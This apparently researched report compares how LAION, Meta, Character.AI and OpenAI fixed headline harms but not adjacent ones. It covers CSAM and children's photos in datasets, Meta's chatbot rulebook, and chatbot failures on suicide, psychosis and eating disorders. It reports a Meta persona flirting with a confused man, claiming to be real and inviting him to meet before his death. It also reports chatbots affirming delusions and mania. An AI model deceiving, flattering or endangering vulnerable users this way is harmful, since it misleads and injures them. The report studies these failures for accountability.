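Many other identifiable children are almost certainly still in the dataset, given how little of it Human Rights Watch examined. The best recent evidence on the scale of the problem comes from DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion entries. It draws on the same web archive and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool in April 2025. They found children's birth certificates and passports, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. They also found 14 images showing a child's face from sites certified under American children's privacy schemes, which suggests about 14,000 in the whole dataset from those sites alone.

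Web scraping has exposed adults too. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 résumés of people they could trace online, and at least 100 million images of faces that its blurring software missed. These figures show what web scraping collects when nobody removes it, but they don't test Re-LAION, because CommonPool has different curators and predates LAION's repair.

Intimate images of adults are harder to assess because nobody has counted the non-consensual ones in either version. The research-safe version probably lost many intimate images along with other sexual content, while the research version still includes most images that scored high but had no suspicious words in their text.

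Hateful captions are another related harm. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran hate speech software on 12.8 million captions from the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged up to 0.7% as hateful, depending on the cut-off, compared with up to 0.6% in LAION's smaller, earlier dataset. Across the roughly 2.1 billion English entries, 0.7% would be about 15 million captions. Not all flagged captions are clearly abusive. One was a political complaint about spending on illegal immigrants. Birhane and colleagues also found that filtering by the image's unsafe score left some hateful text behind, even at strict settings. Re-LAION relies on that kind of score, and no filter for hate appears in LAION's log.

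Removing the links also could not fix models that developers had already trained. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. LAION does not control these models, so we can infer little about its priorities from this limitation.

Even for future models, deleting CSAM links offers only limited protection. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that a model can learn about children from one set of images and about sex from another, then combine the two. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove one of the two subjects from the training data. The research-safe version removes most sexual content, but the research version leaves plenty of both subjects. Filtering out sexual content may also fail.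 The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images with high unsafe scores, but other researchers still got sexually explicit pictures from it.

### LAION's defence

LAION mainly argues that it distributes links, not images. Deleting a link leaves the original photo online, where companies can still collect it for datasets that outsiders can't inspect. LAION told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the best protection was to take children's photos off the public internet, and that parents "should behave responsibly" and not post private information about their children.

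This is true, but it is equally true of CSAM, and LAION removed those links. It also leaves out the captions, which can put a child's name and preschool in the dataset itself, not only on the linked website.

LAION's argument about openness is stronger. Thiel and Human Rights Watch could do their work only because the dataset was public, and the closed datasets of large companies have had no comparable audit. LAION also called the Human Rights Watch sample tiny and handpicked, which is a fair objection to estimating a total from it but not to the finding that the photos were there. LAION disputes that models trained on its data can reproduce personal data verbatim, but Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion produced near-copies of training images.

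Finally, LAION complained that it heard about the Stanford findings from the press, one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. With earlier notice, LAION could have removed the links sooner.

### Does ease of detection explain the gaps?

Ease of detection explains much more here than it did for Meta's ads. LAION could automatically check for CSAM against more than 16 million hashes, but no such list exists for identifiable children. Software can find people in very large datasets, as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* does for 400 million images, but judging age is harder. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, tested ready-made tools on 10,000 images. The most sensitive combination found 75.3% of the images that showed children and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the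 others. Creţu and colleagues later reached 94% using a lot of computation, but that rate would still miss millions of children in a dataset of billions. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a photo and its caption identify the child.

Software can recognise nudity in an image of an adult, but not whether the person agreed to its publication. A hash list would help with images that victims have reported, and Thiel mentioned databases that include known intimate images published without consent. The only lists mentioned in LAION's log are of CSAM.

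The Human Rights Watch photos fit this explanation too, because LAION received the exact links and did not have to detect anything. But earlier complaints do not fit, because LAION disputed them even though the people complaining had already found the material. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the hosting website was responsible. According to 404 Media, a German photographer asked LAION in April 2023 to exclude his pictures, and LAION sent him an invoice for $979 for what it considered an unjustified copyright claim.

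*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) describes a similar contrast on X. In a 2024 audit, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to the platform. X removed no images within three weeks when the reports cited lack of consent, but removed images quickly when the reports cited copyright. Detection was equally easy in both cases, so the difference must have come from how X handled the two types of complaint.

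The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The hash lists made the repair possible, but LAION used them on the dataset only after the Stanford report. Thiel argues that LAION could have filtered out every known CSAM image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child safety organisation. LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged in 2021 that some illegal links might have got through.

The explanation fails most clearly for hateful text. Birhane and colleagues had used free, public software to find it, and published their results the month before LAION began its repair. The software makes mistakes, but the unsafe score does too, and LAION was still willing to delete at least 65 million entries based on that score and some keywords.

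Legal exposure better explains the handling of the hateful text, and LAION's policy supports this explanation. In a legal disclaimer at the end of its log, LAION says it removes illegal content as soon as it learns of it. Copyright complicates this explanation, because *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports numerous lawsuits over the millions of copyrighted images in LAION-5B, yet the repair did nothing about those images. Part of the reason is that copyrighted images are hard to detect. In a sample of 1,308 images, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found watermarks on 13.45%, and LAION's own watermark score caught only about half of them. But LAION also disputed the photographer's claim, whereas nobody disputes that CSAM is illegal. Certainty that the content was illegal seems to have mattered more than the risk of being sued.

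Publicity is difficult to rule out as a reason for the withdrawal, since the press reports and the statement citing the GDPR came on the same day. The children's photos offer a small clue, because LAION promised on 1 June 2024 to remove them, nine days before Human Rights Watch published its first findings. LAION had not yet faced headlines about the photos, though it could surely expect some.

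## Meta's chatbot rules: which passages were removed and which stayed

In August 2025, the Reuters investigation *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed the contents of an internal Meta rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules allowed several kinds of harmful content, including romantic conversations with children. After Reuters asked about them, Meta removed the passages on children and said it had not revised the others that Reuters had raised. One document allowed all of this content, and Meta itself said which parts it had changed, whereas outsiders had to work out what remained after the fixes to Meta's ads and LAION-5B.

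### What the document allowed

The document, which Meta confirmed was authentic, ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the full Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

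The rules set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say, but acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the document. Even so, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers such documents some of the best available evidence of how chatbots can be expected to behave.

The rules allowed five kinds of content that are relevant here:

- Chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although they could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.
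- They could engage in romantic role-play with adults.
- They could demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, despite a general ban on hate speech. One acceptable example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.
- They could give false information. A chatbot could write that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue.
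- They could produce some violent images, such as an elderly person being kicked, but not death or gore.

Horwitz (2025), in a second Reuters report, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, found that Meta's rules allowed chatbots to give false medical information. For example, a chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Horwitz also found that the rules did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting.

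The rules were stricter in other areas. Meta AI could not encourage users to break the law or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice. It had to refuse requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift, and could respond to a request for a topless picture with one of her holding an enormous fish.

### What Meta changed

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. This is how the rules stood when Reuters published its reports:

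| Content | Limit already in the rules | Status in August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic or sensual talk with children | No describing under-13s as sexually desirable | Removed |
| Romantic role-play with adults | None reported | Unchanged |
| False information | A disclaimer in some cases | Unchanged |
| Demeaning statements about protected groups | Ban on other hate speech | Not revised |
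| Violent images | No death or gore | Not revised |
| Chatbots claiming to be real people | None | No rule to remove |

The evidence is strongest for false information and romance with adults, because Horwitz reported that Meta had not changed those particular provisions. For demeaning statements and violent images, the evidence is Stone's general remark that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged. Reuters did not list those passages, but it had evidently asked about the examples on race and violence, because it reported that Meta had no comment on them. Stone also said that Meta was still revising the document, so the table shows the rules as they stood at one point in August.

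The table shows how the rules changed but does not measure what the chatbots did. According to Stone, Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but the company had enforced them inconsistently. The written ban had therefore not reliably prevented the behaviour, and deleting a permission might not either. The surviving passages do not show how often Meta's chatbots wrote racist text or gave false medical advice. There are no known before-and-after counts for any of the harms in the table.

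### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey whose mind had never fully recovered from a stroke. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. In March he began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta.

Horwitz read the full transcript, only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play, but the chatbot flirted with him, professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it assured him that it was and gave him an address in New York. On the evening of 25 March, he hurried out to catch a train there, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

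The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed that notice off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the chatbot's name, next to the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real.

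Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie and other Meta personas still flirted, suggested meetings and insisted they were real. Meta had not announced a fix that this could test, and it may not have known about the death. But by the time Meta edited its rules in August, Reuters had already asked about both the death and the document. Meta removed the passages on children and kept the provision on romance with adults.

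### Later changes for teenagers

Over the next 15 months, Meta added more protections for minors, which soon covered more than romance. It promised to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported. It also introduced limits meant to stop teenagers from discussing self-harm, eating disorders and suicide with its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*.

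In September 2025, Business Insider obtained revised guidelines for the contractors who train Meta's chatbots. According to TechBriefly (2025), the guidelines ban romantic role-play with minors, advice to minors about intimacy, and any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also bar all users, including adults, from asking a chatbot to play a minor in a romantic scene.

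The following month, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. These are chatbots with distinct personalities, most of them created by users. Fortune (2025) noted that parents could not turn off the Meta AI assistant.

In January 2026, Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. The pause also applied to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Adults kept their access, and teenagers could still use the assistant. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that a child safety trial in New Mexico was due to begin within days. A Meta spokeswoman quoted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* said the company paused access because it was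 developing new characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice.

More changes followed later in 2026:

- In July, Meta introduced alerts that tell parents when their children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, reported.
- In October, it let parents see the topics of their children's chats in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.
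- In November, it began to extend its age detection software worldwide. The software moves users it judges to be 13 to 17 into teen accounts, even if they signed up as adults, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

The January pause is good evidence against a strict version of the claim. No court had ordered it, it applied in every country, and it protected teenagers from anything the characters might say, including racist text and false medical claims. The trial may well have prompted the pause, but it addressed much more than the harm that had made headlines.

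Meta is not known to have made a comparable change for adults. It declined to give Reuters the updated rules, and no public version is known. The later rules are known only through the contractor guidelines, and the reported parts of those all concern the sexual exploitation of minors. Meta may since have changed the passages on race, violence, false information or romance with adults, particularly as it was also building new characters for adults, but there is no public evidence either way.

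### What officials and courts asked for

State attorneys general had raised the main harm before Reuters did. In a May 2025 letter to Meta, 28 of them complained that Meta AI exposed children to sexually explicit content and let adults practise grooming on a simulated child (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). The passages allowing romance with children were still in the rulebook more than two months later.

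After the Reuters report, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Their letter concerned sexual conversations with children and cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers towards suicide or murder, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*. MLex quoted the letter as describing conduct that "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws". A letter from Senator Markey's office cited the Reuters report and raised the effect of Meta's chatbots on young people's mental health. Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, PPC Land reported.

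At least one inquiry was wider. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen technology companies for stronger safeguards against sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and "delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Those problems can affect adults as much as children, and they are closer to what happened to Wongbandue.

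The New Mexico case produced a court order on Meta's chatbots. The state had sued in 2023 over the safety of children on Meta's platforms. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to prevent two things:

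- romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18
- adults' use of its chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor

Biedscheid found it foreseeable that "adolescent and other users" would use chatbots in ways that harmed themselves or others. That finding covers adults, but his order protects only minors, who were the subject of the case. The order does not mention false information, demeaning text or ordinary romantic chats with adults.

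The order also applies only in New Mexico and lasts five years. Biedscheid refused to appoint an independent monitor. PBS reported that Meta had no deadline for the changes and said it would appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected an appeal to take "months, if not years", according to News From The States.

Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with more than 50 other attorneys general, subject to court approval. Their lawsuit accused it of designing its platforms to be addictive to children. The terms Meta (2026) announced include daily time limits and night-time blocks for teenagers. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Torrez told Gioino (2026) that he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors, like the one in his state. In most of the country, the settlement left even these interactions,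 the most publicized harm, to Meta's own rules.

### Was the remaining content simply lawful?

Stone called the removed examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which seems inconsistent with three departments' approval of the document. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* (2026) reports that internal documents filed in the New Mexico case indicate that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, let minors use AI companions despite safety teams' warnings about romantic and sexual interactions. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that the state alleges senior management weakened or rejected proposals to restrict such interactions. This suggests that Meta knew of the risk well before Reuters contacted the company, though it doesn't show that Zuckerberg approved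 the specific passages.

Meta did not explain why it kept the other passages. The obvious explanation is that they covered lawful speech, since racist text and false medical claims are mostly legal in the United States. Meta had written these permissions before the incident, which suggests the policy was deliberate. Some of the limits also closely match legal risk. For example, a false claim that a named royal has an infection could be defamatory, and the rules required a disclaimer for it.

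But the law was less settled than this explanation assumes. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that the legal questions remain open and that a platform producing troubling content itself is different from one letting a user post it. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades. Another small clue is that Biedscheid's judgment refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, because they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, but raised neither objection to restricting its chatbots.

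Lawfulness also doesn't explain why Meta kept these particular passages. Its rules banned plenty of other lawful content, including gore and most hate speech. When Horwitz wrote, New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a real person, yet Meta's rules did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be one. Meta's notices might have satisfied those laws, though New York also requires a reminder every three hours.

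A commercial motive is at least as plausible for the rules on romance with adults. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping users engaged. Two of them said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Adults can also consent to role-play, so it is reasonable to treat them differently from children. Neither point justifies the passages on false information and race, since Meta's AI products were open to users aged 13 and over.

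Ease of detection doesn't explain which passages Meta removed, because Meta could delete any passage without software to detect the harm. Severity is a better explanation. Most people would rank the sexualisation of children as the most serious harm, and few patients would believe the advice about crystals. But false medical advice can kill, and Meta also kept the rule that allowed it.

Publicity best explains the timing, since Meta acted after Reuters asked questions and not, as far as is known, in response to the attorneys general's letter in May. Publicity explains less well why Meta removed only some passages, because Reuters also asked about the others and published them in the same story. But the passages on romance with children caused both the most outrage and the greatest legal risk, so this case doesn't show which of the two determined what Meta removed.

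## Chatbots and suicide: whether other mental health harms were fixed too

Since 2024, bereaved families have sued two chatbot companies, Character.AI and OpenAI, over deaths by suicide. Both companies then changed their products. Suicide is the headline harm here, and the adjacent harms are other mental health problems that a chatbot can make worse:

- psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, for example through delusions or hearing voices
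- mania, a period of abnormally high energy and confidence, often with very little sleep
- eating disorders
- emotional dependence on the chatbot itself

Unlike Meta, OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for several of these harms, although it produced them itself.

### The lawsuits

Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with the characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The two sides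 later settled, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

Garcia's suit led to many others. In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and began looking for a buyer while continuing to operate. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

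In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California state court. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and drew him away from people who could have helped. No judgment is known. Many later suits against OpenAI are part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

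New lawsuits over suicides have continued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced another suit over the death of a 15-year-old boy, Mathias Habib.

In a suicide case, the injury is undisputed and very serious. Someone whose eating disorder worsened over months of chatting would find it much harder to prove what the chatbot contributed. Suicide therefore probably creates more legal exposure than other mental health harms, even though a company's liability for it remains unsettled.

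### What the companies changed

Around the time of Garcia's suit, Character.AI added a message that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they write about self-harm. Two months later, it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. It also admitted that its "initial mitigations prioritized acute self-harm" and that other kinds of distress had received less attention. Its example was a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce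 the belief by asking curious questions. This comes close to admitting the pattern this section examines, but OpenAI did not say the law was the reason.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI released the update for such cases that it had promised in the post. It had also introduced parental controls that September that alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In January 2026, it began using software to estimate which users are under 18 so it could apply stricter rules to them.

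| Change | Harms covered | People covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI's crisis message, 2024 | Suicide and self-harm | All users |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats, late 2025 | Anything such a chat might cause | Under-18s |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | Acute distress, plus limits on some other content | Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's |
| OpenAI's model update, October 2025 | Suicide, psychosis, mania, emotional reliance | All users |
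| OpenAI's age prediction, January 2026 | Self-harm, sexual role-play, extreme dieting and other content | Users judged to be under 18 |

Character.AI's ban resembles Meta's later decision to pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. The ban addressed every harm, but only for minors, so an adult with delusions could keep chatting as before. OpenAI's October update is the broadest change in the table because it covered several harms and applied to every user.

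### What California's law names

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It is debatable whether that definition includes a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

As signed, the law requires companies that run such chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

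The company must also disclose that a chatbot is not human if people could mistake it for one. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from them.

Senate Bill 243 does not mention psychosis, mania or eating disorders. A company could comply in full and still let its chatbot agree with a user's delusions. The annual reports will include public figures on crisis referrals, but no equivalent for the other conditions. OpenAI's October update, released ten days before Newsom signed the bill, therefore went beyond what the law requires.

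### The Common Sense Media and Stanford assessment

The most detailed outside test is Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates technology for families and campaigns for children. Its researchers worked with psychiatrists from the Brainstorm Lab at Stanford's medical school.

The testers posed as teenagers and described symptoms to four chatbots:

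- ChatGPT, running GPT-5, on teen accounts with parental controls switched on
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on teen accounts with parental supervision
- Meta AI, on teen accounts
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any teen settings, because Anthropic requires its users to be adults

In one kind of test, the tester sent a single explicit message, such as a statement about wanting to die, and assessed the reply. In the other, the tester revealed symptoms gradually and indirectly over a long conversation, which the psychiatrists considered more realistic. The testers checked whether each chatbot noticed warning signs, judged their seriousness and pointed the user towards suitable help. The report gives the number of conditions as 13 but names only 11: anxiety, depression, ADHD, eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), mania, psychosis,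 self-harm, suicidal ideation and conduct problems.

All four chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide and self-harm significantly better than earlier versions had. They generally took such statements seriously, gave a crisis line number and encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. The testers found that the chatbots consistently missed warning signs of the other conditions.

In one transcript, a tester told Meta AI that shadows spoke with the voice of God. Meta AI asked how these conversations influenced the tester's decisions, then gave advice about protecting an invention from an "evil teacher". When a tester told Gemini they had not slept for two days, it first urged them to rest. But when the tester replied excitedly about being "on top of the world", Gemini praised the energy and drew up a study plan. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had used almost the same situation as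 its example of a gap.

The chatbots failed in subtler ways when testers described signs of eating disorders. Meta AI correctly told one tester that vomiting after meals can be a sign of disordered eating, but dropped the subject once the tester blamed an upset stomach. Gemini gave another tester tips on eating smaller portions. Claude treated similar symptoms as a digestive problem for most of a conversation, and expressed concern only when the tester mentioned rapid weight loss.

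The assessment also found that after OpenAI's October update, ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult, but its behaviour in realistic scenarios was "largely unchanged". When one tester claimed to be God's chosen one, ChatGPT twice recommended talking to an adult but also asked what kind of mission the tester had been chosen for.

### How far the assessment can be trusted

The report describes improvement on suicide but not in other areas, and illustrates this with selected transcripts. It gives no failure rates for the versions it tested or for earlier ones, so readers cannot tell whether Gemini encouraged delusions in most conversations or in a few.

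A more serious problem is that the improvement on suicide appeared mainly in tests with a single explicit message, while most of the failures on other conditions came from long, indirect conversations. Some of the difference between conditions may therefore come from the difference in tests. The report's evidence supports this, since the chatbots also did fairly well on other conditions when the message was explicit, and ChatGPT missed self-harm when a tester only hinted at it in a longer chat and asked for help hiding scars. A fair comparison would test both suicide and psychosis with explicit messages, and then test both with hints.

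Klein (2025) reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that the researchers spent four months testing the chatbots and exchanged thousands of messages with them. But OpenAI's update was only about six weeks old when the researchers last revised their report, so the finding that little had changed must be based on only part of that testing.

Klein also asked the companies for comment. Meta said the tests took place before it introduced important updates, and that it trains its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways. Meta thus named one related harm, eating disorders, but not psychosis or mania. OpenAI objected that the assessment ignored its crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. The objection is fair for the alerts, which the researchers explicitly excluded, but an alert for acute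 distress is of little use if the software does not recognise a manic episode as distress. Anthropic and Google did not reply.

Common Sense Media is a campaigning organisation, so it has a reason to emphasise failures. When it announced the results, it called on companies to extend their safety work "beyond suicide and self-harm" to the full range of conditions that affect teenagers (Common Sense Media, 2025). A finding that companies had so far concentrated on suicide supports that demand. The transcripts are still real, but the organisation's interest in the result is a reason to want the missing failure rates.

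### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's measurements suggest the opposite. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the more technical *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), both from OpenAI, compare ChatGPT's default model before and after the October update in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance (an attachment to the chatbot that damages the user's relationships, wellbeing or duties).

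The company measured the change in three ways. It ran both versions through sets of deliberately difficult conversations and had other AI models grade the answers. It estimated how often ChatGPT's answers fell short in real use. And it asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 answers, this time comparing the new model with an older one, GPT-4o.

| Area | Unsafe answers in the difficult test, August → October | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
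| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 72.7% → 7.4% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% | About 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 12.6% → 6.7% | 65% | 52% |

The first column of figures gives the share of answers that failed the test, and the bottom row covers conversations in which users express an intent to harm themselves. By these figures, the adjacent harms improved more than the headline harm, which would not have happened if only the headline harm had been fixed.

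ChatGPT's August failure rates, 72.7% on psychosis and mania and 12.6% on self-harm, exaggerate the difference between the conditions and so may make the earlier work look narrower than it was. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models got wrong, so the August model was bound to do badly on them. The self-harm test was older, and the company had already had time to improve on it. The large falls in the top two rows also partly reflect the choice of test cases.

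The clinicians' ratings are probably the most informative column because they come from people outside the company, although OpenAI recruited them and chose the material. The clinicians found smaller gains, and the order reversed, with suicide improving most and psychosis least. A fall of 39% still leaves about three-fifths of the poor answers. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the differences between the three areas may not mean much, but the ratings show an improvement in all three.

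These results can be partly reconciled with the Common Sense Media assessment. OpenAI trained its model to avoid affirming delusions, whereas the Stanford psychiatrists wanted a chatbot to recognise a psychiatric emergency and urge immediate help. An answer that gently changes the subject might meet the first standard but not the second. OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but that figure covered only suicide and self-harm. The company published no equivalent figure for psychosis or mania, and long conversations were where the outside testers saw ChatGPT fail.

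OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for its future models, which makes the wider scope more likely to last. No known peer-reviewed study has tested a chatbot with the same prompts for each condition before and after these changes, and settling the disagreement would take a study like that.

### Therapy apps

A later study, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), tested five apps made specifically for mental health care. Researchers and the same Stanford lab conducted more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps, again covering 13 conditions. They rated Wysa, one of the most popular, an "unacceptable" risk. It failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies and responded to OCD in ways that can make the condition worse. Two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the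 tests.

Two apps for schools, Alongside and Sonar, did better. Both back their software with trained people, and in simulated crises one of these people called the test user's guardian within 15 minutes.

Wysa's failures suggest that these conditions are hard to recognise even for a company with strong commercial reasons to do so. A missed condition is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of legal pressure. The study's sponsor had also changed. Common Sense Media's new institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full control over its results.

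### Did the lawsuits come first?

OpenAI's fix for delusions came before the first known suits against it over them, which is not what we would expect if companies fix what people sue them for. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It launched GPT-5 in early August, before the Raines sued, and reported that this model gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The October update followed. The first known suits against OpenAI by people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions came in November 2025, as part of a group of seven. The letter in which 42 attorneys general complained of "delusional outputs" came a month later.

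Publicity explains this order of events better, because newspapers had been reporting on users' delusions since the spring. But a company can face legal risk before anyone sues it. By then the judge in Garcia's case had already let claims against a chatbot company proceed, and OpenAI's lawyers could presumably foresee suits against their own company. Given the dates, OpenAI can't have been reacting to suits over delusions, but it may have been trying to prevent them.

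Character.AI's ban fits the claim more closely. It protected only minors, and it came a year after Garcia's suit and after several other families had sued over harm to their children. Klein calls the ban voluntary, and no court had ordered it, but the company was under considerable pressure from the lawsuits and from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which was demanding information about its chatbots.

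Legal claims have since spread well beyond suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Two of the suits Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 come from people who say they developed psychosis and are now recovering. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely presenting its products as safe, and their examples include delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. They also cite sycophancy as a way to keep users engaged.

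Tech Justice Law says the coordinated cases concern the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default model before the October 2025 update, so these suits do not show that the update failed. But they make it possible to test whether legal exposure drives fixes. Companies faced little legal exposure over dangerous medical advice when Meta left it in its rulebook, and now nine states are suing OpenAI over this and similar harms. If exposure drives fixes, OpenAI's answers on medicine should soon improve faster than its answers on comparable subjects that nobody has sued over.

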